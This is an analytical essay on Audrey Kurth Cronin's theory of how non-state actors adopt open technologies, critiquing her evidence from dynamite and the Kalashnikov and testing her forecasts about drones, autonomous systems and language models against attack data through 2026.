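# Audrey Kurth Cronin on AI, autonomy and robotics in the hands of non-state actors

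## Cronin's theory and the historical cases behind it

Audrey Kurth Cronin is a historian and political scientist who studies terrorism and other violence by private groups. She became known for *How Terrorism Ends* (2009), a study of how terrorist campaigns decline. She taught at American University in Washington before joining Carnegie Mellon in January 2023. According to the university's *Audrey Kurth Cronin Named Director of the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Security* (2023), she is founding director of a research institute there on security and technology.

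Cronin's book *Power to the People* (2020) is about weapons, where they come from, and how and why non-state actors innovate differently from states. A non-state actor is any person or group that uses force without being a government, such as a terrorist cell, militia, insurgency or criminal gang.

Most specialists would have said that terrorist groups hardly innovate and stay with guns and bombs. Cronin accepts much of this. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, a short statement of her argument, she grants that most attacks still rely on familiar tools, or on vehicles and knives. But she objects to the sample behind the specialists' view. As she told her reviewers in Law, Avant and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-14* (2021), a discussion of her book on the scholarly network H-Diplo, good data on terrorism start around 1970. Scholars' knowledge of terrorists' habits therefore comes from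 a period in which governments kept the most dangerous new technology to themselves. She spent ten years collecting data on a longer stretch of history and concluded that the late nineteenth century is the better guide to the present.

### Open and closed innovation

*Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), an article in a US Army journal, gives Cronin's fullest account of her central distinction between closed and open innovation. In closed innovation, states or scientific elites restrict a technology through cost, secrecy, security clearances and the difficulty of the work. Nuclear weapons, radar, battleships and jet fighters came about this way. The military sets the requirements, development is slow, and each generation improves a little on the last. In open innovation, commerce drives the work, and the public can buy, use, alter and combine the products without needing to understand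 them. Firms want the largest possible market, so they make cheap, easy-to-use products that invite tinkering.

Officials who track nuclear or chemical weapons speak of "proliferation". Cronin writes of diffusion instead, arguing that open technologies spread through ordinary trade, as the telegraph and the motor car did. Officials also call a technology "dual use" when it has both military and civilian users, whereas Cronin counts four kinds of user: professionals, "prosumers" (consumers who work at a near-professional level), hobbyists and regular consumers. Any of them can come up with a new use, good or bad, and a government that watches only arms factories and laboratories will miss most of these uses.

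Cronin dates the present open period to 1993. Public money had paid for the underlying research from the 1960s to the 1980s. After the Cold War, the US government moved research funds and tax incentives from defence to civilian industry and let companies develop the results worldwide. ARPANET, a government research network, became the internet, and the main components of the smartphone also came from government programmes. These technologies began closed and became open, so "open" and "closed" describe a stage in a technology's life at least as much as a type of technology, which complicates Cronin's second historical case.

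Cronin dates the last comparable period to the later nineteenth century. Alfred Nobel experimented with explosives in a shed behind the family home, Guglielmo Marconi built his radio in an attic, and the Wright brothers designed their aeroplane in a bicycle workshop. Each invention cost less than $1,000, and no government had commissioned it. All three later became very important in war.

Cronin says such periods give small groups access to three functions that once required a national army: mobilisation (gathering people for violence), reach (striking at a distance) and systems integration (coordinating complex systems). She says they are "good enough to kill and to have widespread political impact", not that they perform these functions as well as an army would. In an early example, Somali fighters in Mogadishu in 1993 used handheld radios and mobile phones to turn out whole neighbourhoods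 against an American raid. The retired US Marine T. X. Hammes recounts that episode in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (2020), his review of the book.

Mobilisation can still take a lot of time, though. Jennifer Spindel, a political scientist who reviewed the book for the roundtable, pointed to Cronin's example of an Islamic State recruiter who reportedly spent up to seven hours a day on Skype with one young woman.

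### The ten features of lethal empowerment

Cronin's theory of "lethal empowerment" describes which new technologies violent individuals and groups will adopt. According to Hammes's full list of features, such a technology is accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable, effective and useful in many contexts. It belongs to a cluster of technologies that magnify one another's effects, as dynamite did with the telegraph and the mass-market newspaper. People also attach symbolic meaning to it, as with the Kalashnikov rifle, which appears on the flag of Mozambique. It is also open to unexpected uses.

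Cronin finds that insurgents have historically adapted common technology and seldom used the newest. This fits the list, which does not include being the best weapon available. *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People* (Stiles, 2023) summarises her argument that insurgents lack the means to develop complex systems, so they buy, steal or repurpose technology that has been around for a while. Nineteenth-century armies wanted long-range artillery and judged dynamite too shattering and unstable for it, but revolutionaries used it to make small bombs that one person could carry. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 used airliners, a technology that was decades old.

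The finding is about what groups can get for themselves, and a government can create exceptions at any time by arming a group. Afghan fighters shot down three Soviet helicopters with Stinger missiles in 1986, and Hezbollah hit an Israeli warship with a cruise missile in 2006. Both weapons came out of closed, state-run development.

In the roundtable, the political scientist Deborah Avant objected that almost all the features on the list describe beneficial technologies equally well. She wrote that the same features allow climate activists to organise and programmers to build tools against a pandemic. Cronin's published response addresses Avant's other criticisms but not this one.

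This is a serious gap, because a ballpoint pen is also accessible, cheap, simple, transportable, concealable and useful in many contexts. The list is good for identifying things that will spread, but most things that spread never become weapons. To tell which ones will, an observer has to rely almost entirely on "effective", and effectiveness for violence is the hardest feature to judge in advance.

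Spindel raised two further doubts about applying the list to the present. Dynamite and the AK-47 were vivid images, but a terrorist holding up a smartphone looks like billions of other people. Nobel also could not track his dynamite after selling it, whereas drones from the Chinese company DJI sent location data to the manufacturer at every launch. Cronin herself discusses this kind of continuing connection to the manufacturer, mostly as a loss for consumers, who no longer fully own what they buy. It also gives manufacturers power over violent customers that dynamite sellers lacked.

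### Dynamite

Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 as a safer explosive for construction and mining. He tried to control it through patents and his own factories but failed, and as many as 125 varieties came onto the market. Governments hesitated to restrict it because demand from railways and mines was so strong. In Oregon it sold for thirty-six cents a pound. The Russian group Narodnaya Volya ("People's Will") killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881, and Irish nationalists and anarchists took up the same explosive. In a review of *Power to the People* for Air University Press, US Air Force captain Matthew Ormsbee cites the book's figure of 52 countries touched by the wave of bombings. According to Hammes, successful bombings drew people to anarchism, and these recruits then carried out more bombings.

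Cronin's central evidence is her finding that the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Stiles gives the distance for Europe as 200 miles. Hammes takes this pattern to mean that attacks followed the spread of production.

This result is weaker than it looks. A circle with a radius of 150 miles covers about 70,000 square miles, more than the area of England. At 200 miles, it is larger than Britain and Ireland together. Twenty or thirty factories, reasonably spread out, would put most of western and central Europe within that distance of a factory. Manufacturers also built near mines, railways and industrial towns, and those regions had angry workers, newspapers and ministers whom bombers might target. Bombings would therefore cluster near factories even if the distance to a factory had no effect on where they happened.

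Cronin writes that people could buy explosives at the local hardware store or by post, which should have made distance from a factory matter less. Knife and pistol attacks from the same decades would make a useful comparison. If they cluster around the factories just as tightly, the 150-mile figure is not evidence that access to dynamite mattered. One could also check whether bombings in a district increased after a factory opened there.

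Timing is also a problem for Cronin's claim that technologies like dynamite were "responsible for the birth of modern terrorism in Europe". She traces the idea of "propaganda of the deed", violence as a political advertisement, to the Italian revolutionary Carlo Pisacane in 1857, ten years before Nobel's patent. Felice Orsini and his accomplices threw bombs at Napoleon III in 1858. Dynamite did not start such attacks, though it very probably made them cheaper and more common.

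Cronin's proposals for digital technology rely on the other inference from this case, which concerns regulation. In Hammes's summary, European governments regulated explosives and bombings fell, while the United States did not and bombings continued until the country dealt with their social causes. Anarchists and unionists carried out 216 bombings in the United States between 1867 and 1934.

That total comes to about three a year for the whole country. Yet by 1908 the *New York Times* was reporting one bombing a month in Chicago alone. Unless that year was unusual, the total omits many explosions, presumably set off by ordinary criminals. A law on the sale of dynamite would have hindered criminals as well as anarchists, so a fair test of it would have to count bombings by both groups.

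Europe and America differed in more than their explosives laws. The historian Richard Bach Jensen studied the diplomatic and police campaign against the anarchists, including the Rome conference of 1898 and the St Petersburg Protocol of 1904. In *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, Jensen (2009) argues that the best explanation for why the violence declined in some countries and not in others is a combination of economic, social and political factors and a systematic government effort to play down the importance of anarchist terrorism. Stiles reports that Cronin herself considers international police and intelligence cooperation essential to the outcome in Europe. And if American bombings stopped once the social causes had eased, they did so without explosives regulation like Europe's. Explosives laws may well have helped in Europe, but this comparison cannot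 show by how much.

### The Kalashnikov

The AK-47 began as a closed innovation. The Soviet army adopted it in the late 1940s, and Stalin guarded it so closely that he would not send it even to North Korea during the Korean War. The outside world got a good look at it in 1956, when newspapers printed a photograph of an insurgent holding one in the Hungarian uprising. Nikita Khrushchev then used the rifle to improve relations with allies and as a kind of export currency. China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany began to manufacture it, and Yugoslavia reverse-engineered its own. Boyd Brown, another of the reviewers in Law and colleagues, retells this history from the book. It means that the rifle first spread because governments decided to spread it, whereas dynamite, Cronin's other main case, spread through commerce from the beginning.

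The rifle appealed to insurgents because it was light, cheap and very reliable, and conscripts could learn it quickly. Hammes adds that it gave small units at least parity with government troops at close range, in fights that the insurgents usually started. Cronin cites estimates that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people a year and outnumber the American M-16 by five or ten to one. The death toll does not show how many of those people would have lived if their killers had carried a different rifle.

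Cronin assesses the Kalashnikov's effect on wars using the Correlates of War Project, a long-running collection of data on armed conflicts. Rebels won 34.9% of the time between 1900 and 1949, and 55% after 1950. She warns that the Kalashnikov is not the only reason for the increase, but considers its growing availability an important one that other scholars overlook.

The number 34.9 also appears in the work of Arreguín-Toft, another political scientist who used the same data. His *How the Weak Win Wars* examined wars in which one side was far stronger than the other, measured by population and armed forces. The two series are probably closely related, and his goes back another century. The percentages below are his, and the numbers of wars are calculated from them.

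| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 4 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 16 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 15 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 22 | 51.2% |

The weak were already doing better in each half-century long before the Kalashnikov existed, and whatever caused the earlier increases may have continued. The last increase is also small in absolute terms, at seven more wars out of 43. Some of those "victories" also depend on how victory is defined. In an earlier article with the same title, Arreguín-Toft (2001) includes weak states alongside rebels, and counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side.

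The Kalashnikov's effect is also hard to separate from the other changes that followed 1945. European empires were breaking up, and nationalists were ready to accept heavy losses for independence. The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in wars abroad. The Second World War had left rifles, mortars, machine guns and men who knew how to use them all over Asia and Africa. The Viet Minh beat the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, two years before the Kalashnikov's public debut in Hungary. Foreign support is particularly hard to separate from the rifle because foreign supporters often supplied it.

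Arreguín-Toft himself attributes the outcomes to strategy. Weak sides lose when they fight the kind of war the strong prefer, and tend to win when they refuse, for example by answering a conventional invasion with guerrilla warfare. Strong sides won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same general approach, and weak sides won 63% of those in which the approaches differed. Wars with differing approaches rose from 5.9% of the total in the early nineteenth century to 22.2% after 1950, as rebels copied Mao's methods.

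This does not refute Cronin's argument, however. Applying those average win rates to the changing mix of wars predicts a rise in the weak side's share of victories from roughly 26% to 33%, but the share rose from about 12% to 51%. Strategy therefore leaves most of the trend unexplained, and better weapons could account for part of the rest. A good light rifle also suits a guerrilla strategy. The evidence is consistent with the Kalashnikov having contributed after the mid-1950s, though by an unknown amount.

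### What two cases can establish

Avant wondered why Cronin had picked dynamite and the Kalashnikov and not other small arms, but called the point "merely a quibble". Cronin answered that she wanted to know how two standouts came to have such an outsized effect when other, sometimes better, technologies did not. She never meant to sample lethal technologies at random. She wrote that no other firearm compares with the Kalashnikov in its impact on political violence. The book does discuss Colt revolvers, Winchester rifles and other guns, and it examines why the explosives ballistite, guncotton and gelignite never caught on as dynamite did.

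That is a good answer for a history of how weapons spread. Two well-documented successes are enough to show that a profitable product can spread beyond its inventor's control and faster than the law can respond, and to trace how it did so. But Avant's quibble is a serious objection to a theory that is supposed to anticipate the next popular weapon. Cronin chose the cases because their impact was huge, so they cannot show how often a cheap, simple, concealable technology becomes a weapon. That would require counting the ones that never did. The failed explosives help a little, but they were dynamite's competitors and do not represent ordinary inventions in general. Ten features are also a lot to draw from two main cases, and dynamite and the Kalashnikov are not enough to establish which of the ten matter most or whether fewer would be sufficient.

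In the Air University Press review, Ormsbee objects to Cronin's analogy. Dynamite exists to blast rock and the assault rifle to kill people, and he thinks it a significant leap from there to social media, 3D printers and civilian drones. He also finds cautionary stories about inventors who never foresaw violence hard to credit when the invention is an assault rifle. Cronin's idea of clusters partly answers the objection to the analogy, since a phone can contribute to an attack in combination with other things. But the harm then depends on the combination, which a list of features describing one technology at a time will not capture.

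More broadly, Avant argued that Cronin sets order against anarchy, assumes that state power usually manages violence for the better, and so ignores how new technology helps malevolent governments. Cronin replied that her question was about non-state actors and that assessing states was not the book's main purpose. She also pointed to state abuses the book does describe, including the National Guard's use of a Gatling gun against strikers at Homestead, Pennsylvania, in 1892. This is a reasonable defence of the book's scope, but it leaves a difficulty for the theory because "empowerment" is relative. A group that acquires drones and encrypted phones has gained little if the police have gained more. In her 2020 article, Cronin herself says that China, Russia and the technology companies are now centralising technology and power.

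The historian Randall Law, who introduced the roundtable and admired the book, regretted its use of David Rapoport's "four waves" model. Rapoport divides modern terrorism into anarchist, anti-colonial, New Left and religious periods, and Cronin links these waves to the technologies of their day. Law objects that the model barely acknowledges terrorism's origins in the French Revolution and leaves out what he considers the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century, waged by the Ku Klux Klan, other white supremacists and government officials after the American Civil War. Cronin responds to the three reviews but not to Law. He thought her framework did not really depend on the model, and he is right about the ten features. His criticism is a bigger problem for the claim that dynamite gave birth to modern terrorism, because lynching required no new technology and some of the people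 behind the white supremacist campaign held public office.

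## What Cronin forecast about robots, autonomous weapons and AI

Cronin published *Power to the People* in November 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Her forecasts about machines come from that book, essays and an interview in 2020, and an opinion article on AI in 2023. She seldom gave dates or numbers. Many of the forecasts also concern what violent groups could do, which is safer to predict than what they will do. Testing the forecasts therefore means supplying some details she left out.

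### Forecasts from the book and from 2020

Cronin gave her broadest forecast in her reply to the reviewers in Law and colleagues. She expected terrorists to keep using guns and bombs but make more use of small drones, robotics, 3D printing, facial recognition and autonomous systems. Attack records would support this if each of the five technologies appeared after 2019 among more groups, and in more countries, than before. The forecast would fail if only government-backed groups used them. Each technology should be scored separately, because she could easily be right about drones and wrong about robots. Drone plots also predate the forecast. Brown pointed out, and Cronin conceded, that a physics student named Rezwan Ferdaus had plotted in 2011 to bomb the Pentagon with a remote-controlled aircraft.

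According to Stiles, Cronin places machines on a spectrum of autonomy. An automatic system reacts directly to a signal from its surroundings once a person has activated it. A semi-autonomous system processes what it senses and suggests an action, which a person must approve. A supervised autonomous system acts on its own processing, but a person can step in. Fully autonomous systems are at the far end of the spectrum, and Cronin said they did not yet exist but were coming.

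Headings in Cronin's chapter on autonomy include "Self-driving Truck Bombs", "Autonomous Swarms" and "Small Autonomous Killer Robots". Hammes reports her claim that all the components of autonomous "slaughterbots" were already on sale. The word comes from a 2017 campaign film about tiny drones that find and kill people without an operator. Her claim may well have been true in 2019, but a group would still have to get the parts to work together, which is a large part of what Cronin calls systems integration. A better test is whether a non-state group, without a state supplier, has used a machine that chose a human target by itself. Each year without such a case makes the availability of the parts look less important.

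Brown adds that Cronin foresaw non-state actors hacking vehicles in the near future. Stiles mentions one of her examples, a 2015 demonstration in which two security specialists remotely disabled the accelerator of a consenting journalist's car. This shows that specialists could hack a vehicle, but only a case involving terrorists would confirm the forecast.

After an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Cronin argued in *The Age of Open Assassination* (2020) that the ban on assassination had mostly protected strong states, and that the United States had now weakened it. She added that facial recognition, smartphones, quadcopters, autonomous systems and other accessible technologies were also "lowering the threshold for lethal reach by minor powers and nonstate actors". That August, she wrote more bluntly in her army journal article that "cheap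 facial recognition tools democratize assassination".

The recent killings and attempts on foreign soil that she listed in January do not show this. They include the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006, the killing of Kim Jong-nam in Kuala Lumpur in 2017 and the attack on Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018. States were behind all of them, and the attackers used polonium and nerve agents, not consumer electronics. These cases support her argument that governments increasingly ignore the ban. Her argument about technology needs cases in which non-state actors used facial recognition, drones or similar tools to find or reach their victims. If assassins continue to rely on published schedules and pistols, that argument fails, even if assassinations become more common.

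Cronin's claim that small groups are now "good enough to kill" is almost impossible to refute as worded, because a person can kill with a kitchen knife. A fair test is whether a technology lets a small group do something it could not do with guns and ordinary bombs, such as hitting a guarded target from a distance.

In Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The Europe Desk Interview* in March 2020, Cronin faced the objection that the recent London Bridge attacker had used knives. She repeated her view that terrorists do not use the newest technology, and said they tend to adopt an innovation in its second and third waves. Many digital technologies were by then well into their third wave. She also thought that new technology attracts terrorists because it attracts the media. She gave the example of the attacker in Halle, Germany, who used some 3D-printed parts and, she said, would have been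 more effective without them.

This explanation is plausible, but it complicates her theory. Her list of features includes effectiveness, yet the Halle attacker apparently chose novelty over effectiveness. If either motive can explain a choice, the theory can explain almost any weapon after the fact. The claim about waves is easier to test, because researchers can measure how long after a product goes on sale it is first used in an attack.

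### The limit she set on AI

According to Spindel's account of the book, Cronin forecast that non-state actors, who were using autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, would continue to do so but were unlikely to obtain or adopt "full artificial intelligence". Spindel inferred that such groups would be in a "goldilocks zone", where they would know enough to use the products but less than the states and companies that develop them.

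It is not clear what Cronin meant by "full". In Stiles's account, full autonomy and AI are the same thing, at the far end of the spectrum. If so, the limit is hard to reconcile with the claim about small killer robots, since groups can hardly be close to assembling them from shop parts and also unlikely to get them. In the March interview, however, she reserved the most advanced category for artificial general intelligence, a machine that could reason for itself across many subjects. She thought serious worry about it was probably "many decades" away, but she wanted work on ethics and safe practices to begin at once. By August she was listing "simple forms of artificial intelligence" among the technologies accessible to all, and the book's abstract also includes AI among technologies that have already spread to ordinary people.

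Cronin therefore more likely meant general intelligence, which removes the contradiction. That reading also makes the limit very hard to break, because terrorists in 2020 could not have adopted something no laboratory had built. Her rule about waves suggests a more testable claim, that non-state actors use AI well behind the best available at the time.

### Language models, 2023 and after

ChatGPT was a problem for the demanding version because when a company sells access to its newest model, a terrorist and a government ministry can start using much the same product on the same day.

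In a July 2023 opinion article for Fox News, Cronin mainly contrasted China, which regulated commercial AI strictly and military AI hardly at all, with the United States, which did the reverse. Near the end she warned that accessible large language models (AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions and write code) could produce disinformation on an enormous scale, write software "for nefarious purposes" and "produce novel biological toxins". She added that they could put millions of people out of work and destabilise democracies.

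The three warnings about misuse need different tests. Counting posts can easily confirm disinformation on an enormous scale, but its importance depends on whether anyone believes the posts or acts on them. For malicious software, strong evidence would be a case in which an attacker with little programming skill built a working tool with a model's help. The warning about toxins is the least clear, because a model produces only information and a person still has to make the substance. The sensible version of that warning is about uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with a model than with other resources, such as textbooks and search engines. Researchers can measure uplift in a controlled trial.

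The article in effect revises the earlier limit, although Cronin does not mention this. In 2020 she described the AI available to the public as simple. By 2023 she was attributing dangerous scientific and technical abilities to AI that anyone could use. Read strictly, the two claims can still be reconciled, since a language model of 2023 was not a general intelligence. But the old forecast was reassuring because it limited ordinary people to modest AI, and the new warning removes that limit. Cronin does not say in the article that terrorists will use language models, so on that question she is warning only about what the models can do.

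Her distinction between open and closed innovation also fits these models awkwardly. She observed in the article that computing power is so expensive that only a few companies have the leading models. In her terms, building a model is therefore closed, but using one is open. The company can still watch its customers and cut them off, much as the drone maker DJI could track its aircraft. Open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them, remove most of that control, which makes them the closest thing in AI to Nobel's dynamite after it left the factory.

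Cronin's later public work on AI has dealt less with non-state violence. In July 2025, according to her ExpertFile profile, *Audrey Kurth Cronin*, she described expanding the energy supply for AI as a chance to protect infrastructure against cyber threats. In 2025–26 she moderated three series of talks at her Carnegie Mellon institute, where speakers discussed military AI, state secrecy, the supply of computer chips and rivalry between governments (Regan, 2026, *Critical Crossroads*). Of these statements, the 2023 article is the latest on dangerous uses of AI by the public.

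### A quadcopter and a language model compared

The ratings below apply the ten features of lethal empowerment to two products that almost anyone can get. They are the author's own, not Cronin's, and concern physical violence. A high rating is worth two points, a medium rating one and a low rating none.

| Feature | Consumer quadcopter | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | High: ordinary shops sell it | High: needs only a phone or computer |
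| Cheap | High: often a few hundred dollars | High: free, or a small monthly fee |
| Simple to use | High: software keeps it steady | High: the user types a question |
| Transportable | High: fits in a bag | High: nothing to carry |
| Concealable | Medium: small, but people can see and hear it fly | Medium: no object to find, but the company may keep records |
| Effective | Medium: can do harm directly, with a small load | Low: a person still has to carry out the attack |
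| Useful in many contexts | Medium: filming, scouting, attack | High: almost anything involving text or code |
| Part of a cluster | High: works with phones, cameras and online video | High: works with search, software and image tools |
| Symbolically resonant | Medium: the object is ordinary, the footage is not | Low: nothing to hold up |
| Open to unexpected uses | High | High |
| **Total out of 20** | **16** | **15** |

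The totals are almost equal, even though a quadcopter can carry out an attack, while a language model can help someone prepare one if its answers are good enough and the person can act on them. If the ratings also covered attacks on computers, the model would rate at least medium for effectiveness, and the totals would be equal.

Adding up the features is probably a mistake in any case, because the ballpoint pen gets 12 points from full marks on six features alone. Effectiveness looks more like a requirement than just one of ten features, and it is also the rating people disagree about most for AI. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, assesses that language models make some terrorist activities more efficient, but that there is limited evidence so far of a significant gain in operational capability.

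Part of the difficulty is that the list suits weapons better than it suits AI assistants. Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, separate tactical innovation, such as new methods of attack, from operational innovation, such as new ways of making propaganda or raising money. A quadcopter is mostly a tactical innovation. A language model could matter a lot to operational innovation even if it never scores well as a weapon.

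Spindel doubted whether everyday devices can serve as symbols, and noted that Walmart and Target sell small drones. Her doubt applies to both drones and chatbots, because civilians use them for harmless purposes every day. The Kalashnikov is also common, but a rifle always looks like a weapon. Cronin did not answer this point directly. Spindel also asked whether violent groups could change how people think about war, and Cronin said yes, citing the appeal of guns and tactical gear among domestic extremists. Her example somewhat supports Spindel's doubt, since guns and tactical gear are old symbols.

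### Her proposals, and the argument over regulation

Cronin wants companies that profit from open technologies to take safety seriously. According to Hammes, she would threaten their profits through "thoughtful regulation" and by holding them accountable for telling the public about the risks of their products. Stiles writes that she also wants strict industry guidelines and public education in online literacy, which would make individuals harder to target.

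In August 2020 Cronin called for security standards for internet-connected devices, stronger privacy standards, legal rights over personal data and better protection of databases against hacking. In the March interview she suggested geofencing around private houses (software that keeps drones out of a marked area) and more uniform international rules on which 3D-printing files people may download. By 2023 she was citing requirements in China's draft AI rules, including company liability for harm and security assessments before a model's release, and saying that similar measures would benefit democracies too.

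These measures would work unevenly. A geofence would stop a careless neighbour and perhaps an impulsive attacker, but would do little to stop a militia that builds its own aircraft. Assessing a language model before release could reveal a dangerous ability while the maker still controls the model. Once a company has published an open-weight model, governments cannot recall the copies, though they can still punish the company.

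Avant agreed with Cronin that regulation need not mean strangulation, but objected that Cronin did not show how to regulate without it, especially since Cronin admits that policymakers lack technical knowledge. Because the features on Cronin's list also fit beneficial technologies, a rule aimed at terrorists can easily hurt everyone else. Avant feared that bad rules could push well-meaning citizens into breaking the law, and gave the leaker Edward Snowden as an example. She also warned that narrow interests can capture governments. She wanted more attention to bodies such as the Global Network Initiative, which brings companies, civil society groups and academics together to limit repressive and violent uses of the internet.

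Cronin replied that governing the internet was a different subject, since some of the technologies in her book, such as quadcopters flown by radio, do not use it. She denied treating states as the only governors of technology and listed international and private bodies that work on robotics and AI. She also quoted her own conclusion that the answer was "not necessarily more traditional security". She asked for a "middle way" between the repression of authoritarian states and the laissez-faire approach of the United States. She predicted that without a change of course, the country would see more events like the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

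The reply deals fairly well with the charge that she trusts only governments, but it leaves the practical question open, because almost everyone favours some middle way between anarchy and dictatorship. A usable proposal would have to specify which products need testing, who tests them, what counts as failing and what happens to products that fail. Cronin made her most practical suggestion in the 2020 interview, when she urged legislatures to hire staff who understand technology, since members of Congress have no time to become experts themselves.

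Her 2023 article is more specific about the rules, but it also partly supports Avant. Cronin argued that Americans who feared that regulation would make them lose to China had overlooked how strictly China regulated its own companies. But she also wrote that China was slowing its domestic AI innovation, and that the search company Baidu's chatbot was years behind ChatGPT. This is close to the drawback Avant had in mind. Cronin could fairly respond that much of the delay came from political censorship, which requires censored training data or large numbers of human reviewers, and which a democracy would not copy. However, she did not separate the effect of censorship from that of the safety rules, and the case for her middle way depends on the safety rules having only a small effect.

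## The record of attacks with drones and autonomous systems

When Cronin forecast that terrorists would use drones more, the Islamic State had already run a large campaign with consumer models. In October 2016, a bomb hidden in one of its drones killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining the drone. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, puts the peak in the spring of 2017, during the battle for Mosul, when the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. In September 2017, observers reported only seven sightings of its drones.

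General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, gave a much higher figure. In a speech reported in *Armed ISIS drones were 2016's most daunting problem* (Larter, 2017), he recalled 24 hours when "there were 70 drones in the air" and the Iraqi offensive nearly stopped. His figure covers one exceptional day and counts drones, not attacks. Some of the drones may only have been scouting or filming.

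The campaign closely fits Cronin's account of open innovation. According to Rassler, the group and its agents bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, and a central bureaucracy turned them into weapons. The group used the drones to drop bombs, scout, film propaganda and guide suicide car bombers through the streets. The drones did not kill large numbers of people, but for a while coalition troops could only respond to them with small-arms fire.

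All this made Cronin's forecast about drones fairly safe. In July 2018, more than a year before her book came out, Rassler predicted that other types of groups would use similar drones in other conflicts, and would fly more of them at once. He extrapolated from one campaign, without using a list of ten features.

### Counting the attacks

*Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) provides the best worldwide count by year and group. Haugstvedt searched news alerts, conflict maps, an existing terrorism database and social media, and found 1,122 attacks with armed drones by non-state actors from 2006 to 2023. Hezbollah carried out the first in 2006, and the next recorded attack came eight years later. The annual number peaked in 2017, almost entirely because of the Islamic State, and did not pass that level until 2023.

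The Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, carried out 431 of the attacks and the Islamic State 257. The Middle East and North Africa accounted for 91.3% of the total. Half of the attacks were aimed at military targets, and 79% involved a single drone. About 51% reached their target, while defenders intercepted 37%.

Haugstvedt counted 494 deaths, but at least 200 of them came from two attacks in which the attackers used missiles as well as drones. Without those two, the average is about one death for every two attacks with a known toll. The tolls are also uncertain. Haugstvedt gives 111 dead for a Houthi strike on a Yemeni military camp in January 2020, which appears to be one of the two, but the Lowy Institute's *High-tech drones are changing warfare* gives 79.

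Haugstvedt's count must also miss many attacks. At Rassler's rates, the Islamic State would have carried out between 180 and 300 drone bombings in three months of its 2017 campaign, yet Haugstvedt lists 257 for the group's entire history. He included only incidents whose date, place and target he could verify, so he lists 22 for Mexico, where officials report substantially more. A second database, GTTAC, uses a US legal definition of terrorism. It lists 810 drone attacks and an estimated 1,300 deaths, and differs from Haugstvedt's more on deaths than on attacks.

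Most of the more recent figures come from ACLED, which monitors armed conflict worldwide. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) reports that 469 non-state groups had used drones in attacks in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Swissinfo cites a Danish research institute's figure of just over 65 armed groups that possess drones. Such a large gap must come mainly from differences in what each source counts as a group. ACLED includes gangs and local militias, which are numerous in countries like Myanmar.

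The number of "air/drone strikes" in ACLED's data is also an imperfect measure of drone use, because it misses many drones and includes crewed aircraft. According to its coding guide, ACLED (2026) records all strikes by the same attacker on the same place and day as one event. If a drone drops a grenade during a gun battle, ACLED records the event as a battle. Interceptions have a separate category.

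### The record up to late 2026

The record in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, begins in September 2023, when JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate there, dropped two bombs from a quadcopter on a rival militia in Mali. Neither exploded. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports ACLED data showing 187 drone attacks by JNIM from then until mid-November 2026. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist group, and its predecessors carried out another 48. The Islamic State's West African branch had used attack drones 15 times since 2024. The fighting has also spread east, where rebels reportedly used drones in an attack on Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, in October 2026.

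Criminal and rebel groups in Colombia have taken up drone attacks even faster. The Guardian reported ACLED counts of 38 drone attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted none in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025. The number of affected municipalities rose from 12 to 41 in a year. Most of the attacks targeted police, soldiers or rival groups.

A regional war began in the Middle East in late February 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran-Backed Iraqi Militias Targeted Six Regional Countries with Drones* (2026) surveys the militias' campaign since then. Arab News' *How Iran built Iraq's powerful network of militias* (2026) reports that in late July, more than 30 drone attacks in three days on Saudi oil infrastructure and American military sites led to joint US-Saudi strikes inside Iraq.

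| Source | Period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haugstvedt | 2006–2023 | Non-state attacks with armed drones, worldwide | 1,122 |
| ACLED | Five years to 2025 | Non-state groups that used drones in attacks | 469 |
| Corey-Boulet and colleagues | September 2023 to mid-November 2026 | Attacks by JNIM, the FLA and its predecessors | 235 |
| The Guardian, from ACLED | 2025 | Drone attacks in Colombia | 149 |
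| The Guardian, from the defence ministry | 2025 | Drone attacks in Colombia | 333 |

The Middle East's share of attacks has almost certainly fallen. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues still put it at more than 90% in October 2025, in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones*, close to Haugstvedt's figure. But Haugstvedt's data contain only about 98 attacks outside the region in 18 years, and Colombia alone had more than that in 2025, even by ACLED's lower count.

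Cronin was right that drone use would spread. Many more groups in more countries use drones than in 2019, and plenty of those groups have no government backing. The counts cover only aircraft, so they are not evidence for or against her forecasts of self-driving truck bombs or ground robots.

### Consumer drones and state-supplied drones

Cronin's theory explains the Islamic State's use of quadcopters, but a military drone that a government gives to an allied militia is a traditional arms transfer, like the Stinger missiles sent to Afghanistan. The totals for drone attacks include attacks with both kinds of drone.

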